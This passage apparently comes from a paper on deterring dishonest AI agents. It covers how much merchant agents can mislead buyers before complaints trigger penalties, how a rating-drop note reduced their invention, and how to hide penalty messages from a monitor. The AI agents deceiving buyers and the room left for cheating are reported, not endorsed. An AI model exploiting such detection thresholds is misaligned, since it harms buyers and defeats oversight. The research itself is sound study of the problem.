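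This tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational merchant could mislead 2.3 percent of buyers without exceeding the limit. If only 30 percent of misled buyers complained, the merchant could mislead 8.8 percent. Deterrence collapsed as the rate of real complaints approached the rate of mistaken ones. A and B face the same problem when d is close to a.

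The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. They became much more honest only when the program also added a note after each fall in their rating, telling them to watch their rating and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect. The condition (d − a)L ≥ G assumes that A weighs the expected penalty against the gain, and a language model may not do this unprompted. A's owner might therefore have to tell the agent when it loses a deposit. The preparation program would then have to remove that message from the records before the monitor reads them, so that it doesn't influence the next verdict.
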